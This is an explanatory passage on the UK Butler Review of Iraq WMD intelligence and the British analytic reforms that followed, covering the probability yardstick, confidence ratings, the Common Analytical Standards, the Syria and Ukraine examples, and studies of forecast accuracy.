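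The Butler Review traced another part of the problem to the early 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been closer to a nuclear weapon than Western intelligence had suspected. Past underestimates affected later assessments more than past overestimates did. When the JIC had good reason to adopt a worst-case estimate, it usually labelled it as one, but later papers tended to drop the label. Estimates "shorn of their caveats" could then become the "prevailing wisdom". If Iraq's own declarations fell short of an inflated estimate, its record of lying to inspectors could make the gap look like new evidence of deceit.

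### The language of assessments

The JIC customarily gave ministers its best conclusion as key judgements. Witnesses told the review that papers that used "on the one hand" and "on the other" did not help ministers. Because the JIC did not attach levels of confidence to its key judgements and had to agree on a single text, it expressed its doubts through small differences of wording.

Some readers believed that the JIC intended important distinctions between "indicates", "demonstrates" and "shows", or between "we assess", "we judge" and "we believe". Other witnesses told the Butler committee that there was no established glossary and that drafters used their natural language. The DIS analysts had therefore argued for "indicates" over "shows" when neither word had an agreed meaning.

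The review recommended that the JIC state any significant limits of the intelligence alongside its key judgements, and that the intelligence agencies and analysts look again at their conventions, but it did not propose a glossary. It noted that American estimates sometimes included levels of confidence and notes of dissent, which might stop readers from treating a judgement as more certain than the analysts intended.

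### Whose name should be on the document

Scarlett and the JIC had taken charge of the dossier to keep it faithful to the intelligence, and the review called their motives "commendable". But it concluded that making the JIC's authorship public had been a mistake, because people relied on the intelligence more than was justified. It blamed the mistake on a collective decision and hoped that Scarlett would still take up his post as the next chief of SIS.

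The review set out three ways of publishing intelligence in future. The government could write its own document, have the JIC clear the intelligence in it, and publish it without the JIC's name. It could print JIC-endorsed material separately from its own argument. Or the JIC could publish a complete assessment with all its usual warnings, which might be less persuasive, but that was "the price of using a JIC assessment". Butler and his colleagues greatly preferred the first option. It would protect the JIC from controversy but leave ministers to decide how many of the warnings the public saw.

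### Critics of the "no distortion" finding

The review found "no evidence of deliberate distortion or of culpable negligence" in the JIC's assessments, and nothing to support the allegation that anyone had knowingly embellished the dossier. Disarmament Diplomacy, an arms-control journal, reported that many people had considered Hutton's report a whitewash and were surprised to find serious criticism in Butler's. An article published by the CIA gave a milder reading, noting that the review contained no damning verdict of groupthink and treated most of the causes as specific to Iraq. That reading fits what the review said about SIS's sources, but it fits less well with the findings about worst-case estimates and undefined words, which could have affected an assessment of any country.

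A commentator on the Hutton report argued in Times Higher Education's *'Cherrypicking' a fight with Saddam* that political spin has always relied on selective presentation rather than falsification. If so, an inquiry could find every statement defensible and still miss the complaint about selection. The Butler Review documented the selection in detail, but it treated the result as a weakness in drafting and did not examine who had gained from it.

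Michael Herman, an intelligence scholar who had submitted reform proposals to the review, was more interested in how officials had behaved. In a 2014 essay that appears in Schaefer (2024), *Butler Reviewed*, he wrote that they had been uncertain about the main questions but "not determined enough in their uncertainty". He thought that years of pressure to produce positive key judgements rather than noncommittal ones might have contributed. In his view, intelligence had come to act as the government's "counsel for the prosecution" when it should have been the judge of the evidence. His account explains more than the theory of a plot does, because it accounts for the firm judgements in secret papers that were never meant to persuade the public.

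The Iraq Inquiry was more critical than the Butler Review, concluding in 2016 that the government had presented the threat from Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. It found that public statements had been firmer than the JIC's assessments since late 2001, well before the dossier, and that government briefings continued to omit the limits of the intelligence afterwards. The habit of referring only to "weapons of mass destruction" had also probably made Iraq seem more dangerous than the detailed assessments did. Chilcot chaired the Iraq Inquiry and had sat on the Butler Review, so the two were not wholly independent. But the Iraq Inquiry covered a longer period, and its evidence makes it harder to treat the dossier as a single lapse by hurried drafters.

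### The government's answer

Blair accepted the Butler Review's conclusions in full on the day they appeared. In March 2005 the Cabinet Office set out the resulting reforms in *Implementation of its Conclusions*.

| Failing | Reform |
|---|---|
| DIS experts could not see an important report | SIS and the DIS agreed a procedure for showing sensitive reports to more people "when necessary", and other agencies adopted it |
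| SIS checked some sources poorly | A senior SIS officer would work full time on the quality of reports and the evaluation of sources |
| Nobody tested the prevailing view | A new team in the Assessments Staff would review and challenge JIC assessments |
| Key judgements omitted the limits of the intelligence | Each JIC paper would carry an "Assessment Base" box, setting out the extent and depth of the information behind it |
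| JIC papers did not record dissent | Minutes would record minority views, and the chairman would note any unresolved dissent on the face of the paper |
| Worst-case estimates lost their labels | The JIC would normally give the most likely case, and say clearly when it was giving the worst |
| DIS staff had no confidential channel for dissent | A nominated officer would hear their concerns |
| The dossier mixed assessment with advocacy | Any future publication would separate the government's case from the JIC's assessment |
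| Analysts had no common profession | The Cabinet Office would appoint a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis (PHIA) |

The review had found evidence that wider access could work. In the operation against A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad, the agencies had decided early on to share all information at working level, however sensitive. The 2005 procedure was more cautious. The government did not say who would decide when wider access was necessary. In September 2002, Dearlove had made that decision.

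The challenge team was a more definite improvement. The review had found that the Assessments Staff had limited scope to challenge accepted views formally. With a standing team, a challenge no longer depended on someone having enough doubt to ask for one. But the team also had to co-ordinate papers on unstable countries and write warnings about the year ahead. The Assessments Staff as a whole was to grow by about a third.

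The rules on dissent would have helped Jones less than they appear to. The chairman would add a note to a JIC paper only when the committee itself could not agree, and Jones's chief, who sat on it, had approved the dossier. The minutes might have helped more, because they would also cover disagreements in the expert groups that discussed drafts. The confidential officer could listen to an analyst's worries but had no power to delay a text, and the dossier came out five days after Jones wrote his minute.

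The "Assessment Base" box addressed the problem of buried warnings, but it was for officials and ministers. The public would benefit only if the government published the box along with the judgements. The government also circulated a confidential guide to the limits of intelligence among its own readers.

The government did less than the review had asked on two points. It agreed that having an intelligence specialist as deputy chief of defence intelligence had advantages, but said the post needed wider skills and offered more staff training instead. The review had also suggested that a scientist advise the Cabinet Office part time, but the government saw no need because it already had a chief scientific adviser.

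### The new head of analysis

The PHIA's original duties were mostly about people. The PHIA would advise on gaps and duplication in the government's analytical skills, and on how to recruit analysts, develop their careers and move them between departments and outside bodies. The PHIA would also advise on analytical methods and develop more substantial training for analysts across government. None of these duties gave the PHIA authority over the wording of an assessment, and the post was in a secretariat headed by the chairman of the JIC.

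Outsiders cannot easily tell how well most of the reforms have lasted, because JIC papers and minutes remain secret, but the chairmanship is easier to follow. The Butler Review recommended a chairman who was "demonstrably beyond influence" and probably in his last job, and the government promised to appoint on those terms. Scarlett had gone on to run SIS after chairing the JIC. Madeleine Alessandri instead retired after three years as chair, according to the UK Government's *New Head of the Joint Intelligence Organisation Appointed*, which announced Adrian Bird as her successor.

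The PHIA has survived too, but with less independence at times. The wiki Powerbase's *Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis* names Jane Knight as the first holder, in 2005. Another Powerbase entry describes a period when the JIC chairman also held the title, so the same official was responsible for analytical standards and approved the government's most important assessments. Powerbase now lists the PHIA as a separate post, renamed Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which still reports to the chairman.

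## Analytic standards and the language of probability since 2005

British analysts now have a glossary, the probability yardstick, that ties terms such as "likely" to ranges of numerical probability. The Butler Review did not propose a glossary for JIC papers. The yardstick came from Defence Intelligence, whose specialists had lost the argument over the dossier's wording in 2002.

### Where the yardstick came from

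The intelligence scholar Philip Davies, in *The Defence Intelligence Daily 'Intelligence Update'*, traces the "Uncertainty Yardstick" to a review of analytical methods that Stuart Jack led after the invasion of Iraq. The review produced a set of prescribed terms for expressing doubt, which became the Yardstick. Defence Intelligence (2023) dates its invention only to "the early 2000s".

Jack's review was probably the study of analytical support that the government mentioned in its March 2005 reply to Butler and colleagues. The government said that "a senior FCO [Foreign Office] official", whom it did not name, had led the study and finished it on 31 January. Davies describes Jack's review as internal to Defence Intelligence, but its report was a Cabinet Office document, which fits a study for the whole intelligence community better.

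PHIA later took over the yardstick, revised it and renamed it, and analysts across government now use it.

### The seven ranges

The current version appears in PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10 to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25 to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to just under 50% |
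| Likely or probable | 55 to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80 to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95 to just under 100% |

The gaps between the ranges are deliberate. According to Defence Intelligence, a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. An analyst who puts the chance of something at 37% has to round it to "unlikely" or "realistic possibility". There is also no term for an even chance, so analysts have to decide which side of 50% they are on.

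Some of the terms have changed meaning. Davies gives the older yardstick's figures, 25 to 50% for "realistic possibility" and 75 to 85% for "highly likely". A "realistic possibility" could once mean a one in four chance, but now means slightly less than an even chance. An old and a new assessment of the same threat could therefore both use the phrase even though the analysts' estimate had nearly doubled.

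PHIA uses words because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. It also wants analysts to stop writing "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which doesn't indicate how likely Y is. The original yardstick discouraged "can", "could", "might" and "may" for the same reason. Under it, the dossier's drafters would have had to decide how likely the claim was, instead of writing either "may be able to deploy", which is vague, or "are able to deploy", which leaves no room for doubt.

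### What "probably" would have meant in 2002

On the current yardstick, Jones's judgement that Iraq had "probably" continued to produce chemical agent would mean a chance of about 55 to 75%, leaving a 25 to 45% chance that it had not. The scale has no equivalent for the foreword's "beyond doubt", because even "almost certain" means less than 100%.

Doubts also accumulate when one judgement depends on another. As an illustration, with invented judgements, suppose that analysts think it likely that Iraq has usable chemical weapons. They also think it likely that, if it has them, its troops could fire some within 45 minutes. The chance that both are true is the first probability multiplied by the second:

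- at the bottom of the range, 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30
- at the top of the range, 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56

The combined claim, that Iraq has chemical weapons it can fire within 45 minutes, therefore has a probability of about 30 to 56%. Over most of that range, the claim is more likely false than true. If it also depended on a third "likely" judgement, such as that the order would reach the troops, the range would fall to about 17 to 42%.

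Few readers who see "likely" twice in a paragraph will do this calculation. In its published guidance, PHIA does not tell analysts to do it for them, although analysts could easily give the combined claim its own probability.

### Confidence ratings

Two analysts might both write "likely", one after reading years of intercepted messages and the other after reading a single piece of hearsay. PHIA therefore has analysts add an analytical confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which describes how sound the basis of the judgement is. They choose it by considering three criteria:

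- **Information base:** the information and sources behind the assessment.
- **Analytical rigour:** how the analysts examined that information.
- **Complexity and volatility:** how far the subject itself makes judgement difficult, for example because events are moving quickly.

Analysts add a short statement to the rating that explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, how it affects the judgement and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

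In 2002 the drafters and the DIS analysts tried to express both kinds of doubt with a single verb. With a separate confidence rating, Jones could have accepted that the 45-minute claim was plausible and still given it low confidence. The rating would have helped less with the secret SIS report of 11 September, because the officials who had read it trusted it and might well have given it high confidence.

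### The Common Analytical Standards

In March 2025 PHIA (2025) also published the eight standards that it expects British intelligence assessments to meet.

| Standard | What analysts should do |
|---|---|
| Independent | Resist pressure to shape an assessment to a policy or political view |
| Clear | Separate information from assumptions, and explain uncertainty and changes from earlier judgements |
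| Comprehensive | Use all available and relevant sources, and identify the important gaps |
| Auditable | Keep a fully referenced version that includes the evidence against each judgement |
| Relevant | Answer the customer's question |
| Rigorous | Use suitable methods and compare rival hypotheses |
| Objective | Allow for their own biases, and make judgements that evidence could disprove |
| Timely | Deliver the assessment while it is still useful |

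The audit rule would have made the biggest difference to the dossier, because a referenced draft would have shown what evidence, if any, the drafters relied on when they removed "may" from the 45-minute claim.

The standard on sources requires analysts to use all "available" information, but PHIA does not say who decides whether a compartmented report is available to them. Jones's branch could have met this standard without seeing the report of 11 September.

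Under the "Clear" standard, analysts should tell customers about significant disagreements they cannot resolve. PHIA's example is a disagreement between two departments. Jones disagreed with his own superiors, so an official who read the rule narrowly could still have left out his objections.

American analysts work to nine standards, which Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2019) list in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*. One is that an analyst "makes accurate judgments and assessments". None of the eight British headings mentions accuracy, but PHIA does ask for judgements that state a probability and a timeframe, which would let someone check them later.

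### Who has to follow them

The civil service created an Intelligence Analysis Profession in 2013. It has over 1,700 members, according to the Joint Intelligence Organisation, the part of the Cabinet Office that includes PHIA. PHIA heads the profession, maintains its standards and runs experiments in crowd forecasting, and a training academy teaches its methods. According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023), every member who does all-source assessment is subject to the standards and uses the yardstick.

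The framework also covers pressure from policymakers. Junior analysts should escalate their concerns, while more experienced analysts should "resist pressure to portray the world as policy-makers might wish it to be". At the next level, analysts should resist such pressure whether "conscious or otherwise". A written audit trail might help a colleague spot unconscious pressure, which Lord Hutton could not rule out in Scarlett's case.

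Defence Intelligence, formerly the DIS, is now part of a larger organisation. The Ministry of Defence's *UK launches new Military Intelligence Services as hostile threats surge* announced on 12 December 2025 that every intelligence unit in defence would come under one body, the Military Intelligence Services, led by the chief of defence intelligence. Major General Matthew Jones was due to succeed Adrian Bird, whom the government chose to chair the JIC, as chief in the summer of 2026. The reorganisation was meant mainly to speed up the flow of intelligence between the services, and the Ministry of Defence still names PHIA as the authority on standards for all-source assessment.

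Analysts now also have to describe the uncertainty in findings that come partly from AI. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied this in *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*, which drew on seven months of research in 2023 and 2024 across assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments. Among other things, the institute asked whether decision-makers could judge the limits of assessments that relied on machine learning or large language models. PHIA's standards and its March 2025 guidance on uncertainty do not mention AI, so analysts have to fit such findings into the ordinary confidence rating.

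### The Syria letter

On 29 August 2013 Jon Day, chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), wrote to the prime minister, David Cameron, about a chemical attack in the suburbs of Damascus eight days earlier. The government published his letter and the committee's key judgements, which together make up the JIC's *Syria* (2013). The government used the committee's name, although the Butler Review had preferred to leave it off such documents. But this time it printed the judgements instead of rewriting them as a dossier.

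The committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian regime was responsible. Day added that it had high confidence in all its assessments except the one about the regime's motive for an attack on that scale at that time. He called the intelligence pointing to the regime "limited but growing", and the committee cited only "some intelligence" in its first key judgement.

The wording was still not entirely consistent. The JIC had found "no plausible alternative scenarios" and said that the opposition could not have carried out such an attack. Those findings would more naturally have supported "almost certain" than "highly likely", which on the older yardstick left at least a 15% chance that someone else was responsible. The committee may have been cautious because of Iraq, or it may have used the phrase loosely. The public could not tell which, because Day did not attach numbers to the phrase.

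The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* objected that the conclusion rested largely on precedent and did not explain why the regime would have carried out the attack. Day himself had conceded the point about motive. Unlike the 2002 dossier, the letter gave critics the means to question it.

The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons*, by contrast, said that the American government "assesses with high confidence" that the regime had carried out the attack. This mixes up the two measures that Day kept separate, since a reader cannot tell whether "high confidence" refers to the quality of the evidence or to the probability that the regime did it.

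### The Ukraine updates

Since 2022, Defence Intelligence has given the public far more examples of the yardstick in its regular updates on Russia's war in Ukraine. Davies defends these updates against critics who found them slow and obvious, arguing that checking open sources takes time and that short factual reports are a normal military product. But he criticises their use of the yardstick as "exercises in formal compliance and professional standards box-ticking".

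Davies's best example comes from January 2023, when an update reported that a particular type of Russian missile "highly likely struck" a block of flats in Dnipro, killing at least 40 people. Read literally, this could mean that the building was not hit, or that something else caused the deaths. The doubt was presumably about the type of missile, and Davies rewrites the sentence to say so. In another update, Defence Intelligence wrote that a Russian drone had "likely been one of the most effective new capabilities" of the past year. He asks what is uncertain about that, since "one of the most effective" is already a loose description.

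These examples matter more than his complaint that "likely" is not an adverb, since most readers will forgive that usage. An analyst who adds a probability without deciding what it applies to follows the rule without informing the reader. Davies also argues that this habit is probably widespread in Defence Intelligence's classified work. His evidence is thin, because it relies on the updates, which analysts write quickly, for the public, and in a few sentences, and they may take more care over a long paper for ministers.

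Defence Intelligence explained its terms in February 2023, before Davies wrote, and said that a shared vocabulary helps both analysts and readers. This does not answer his point about how the analysts use that vocabulary.

In the United States, a former analyst made almost the opposite complaint in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*. The analyst wrote that only a "tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they had written or edited used the official seven-part scale, and that most of the time people just wrote "likely" or "unlikely". The analyst proposed cutting the scale to four categories so that more people would use it.

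### Whether readers understand the terms

People often disagree about what probability phrases mean. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski collected more than 150,000 judgements about these phrases through an online quiz and compared them with official scales. Answers for a single phrase varied widely, and he singled out "realistic possibility" for comment. Participants chose to take the quiz, so they may not be typical of ministers or the public.

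Printing the numbers beside the words seems to help readers interpret probability terms as intended. Mandel and Irwin, in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, re-analysed a 2019 experiment that tested the American scale. Participants gave the range of probabilities they took each term to mean. Their answers were closer to the official ranges when the numbers appeared in the sentence than when they appeared only in a separate table. The original analysis penalised participants for giving a narrower range than the official one. When Mandel and Irwin removed that penalty, agreement rose overall but was still highest with the numbers in the sentence.

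This is awkward for PHIA, which puts its numerical ranges in a table rather than in the text. PHIA reasonably objects to exact figures such as 55%, but that objection does not apply to writing "likely (55 to 75%)", because the range is no more precise than the yardstick itself.

A different approach is to choose ranges that match what people already think the words mean. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015) describes such a scale for climate science, built from people's interpretations, and compares it with the UN climate panel's official scale. The researchers also tested the approach with intelligence analysts, and in both fields it communicated better than the existing guidelines. The British government later funded similar work by Dhami, *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*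 (2018). PHIA says that academic research informed its choice of terms and ranges.

### Whether standards make analysts more accurate

The most direct evidence comes from a Dutch study, Manger and van der Weide's *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts* (2025), of 105 reports that trainee analysts wrote on a military course. They marked each report out of 21 against seven of the nine American standards. They also checked whether the predicted events had happened and gave each forecast a Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 25% scores 0.0625 if the event does not happen and 0.5625 if it does.

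The average report earned only 8.2 points for rigour. More rigorous reports tended to have better Brier scores, but the correlation was fairly weak, at −0.36. The link was clearer among the 80 forecasts that leaned one way or the other. The successful ones were considerably more rigorous than the failures, but about a quarter of them came from reports with poor rigour.

Reports that gave an event an even chance were also less rigorous than successful reports, and those events happened only 28% of the time. The trainees seem to have used "even chance" partly to avoid committing themselves, which is an argument for leaving the term off the British yardstick.

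Four of the seven standards, including describing sources well and considering alternatives, had no significant connection with the Brier scores. They can still be useful in other ways. A frank description of the sources would not have made the 45-minute claim any truer, but it would have helped readers judge how far to trust it. The study cannot show that rigour caused the better forecasts, since abler trainees may have been both more rigorous and better at forecasting. The researchers marked the reports after the events, so hindsight could have influenced the marks.

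There is stronger evidence that the yardstick itself loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 numerical forecasts from a tournament on world politics into categories like those that intelligence agencies use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. PHIA could answer that its analysts often judge hidden facts, such as whether a factory is making nerve agent, and have less evidence than people forecasting an election. But the finding suggests that analysts should at least record a number privately, even if they publish only the word.

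Intelligence organisations can check their own record in this way. Canadian researchers scored real intelligence forecasts and reported in Policy Options that the analysts were right most of the time and tended to be underconfident. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling which events would happen. The JIC, by contrast, had been overconfident about Iraq, and nobody could score its judgements until the inspectors had searched the country.
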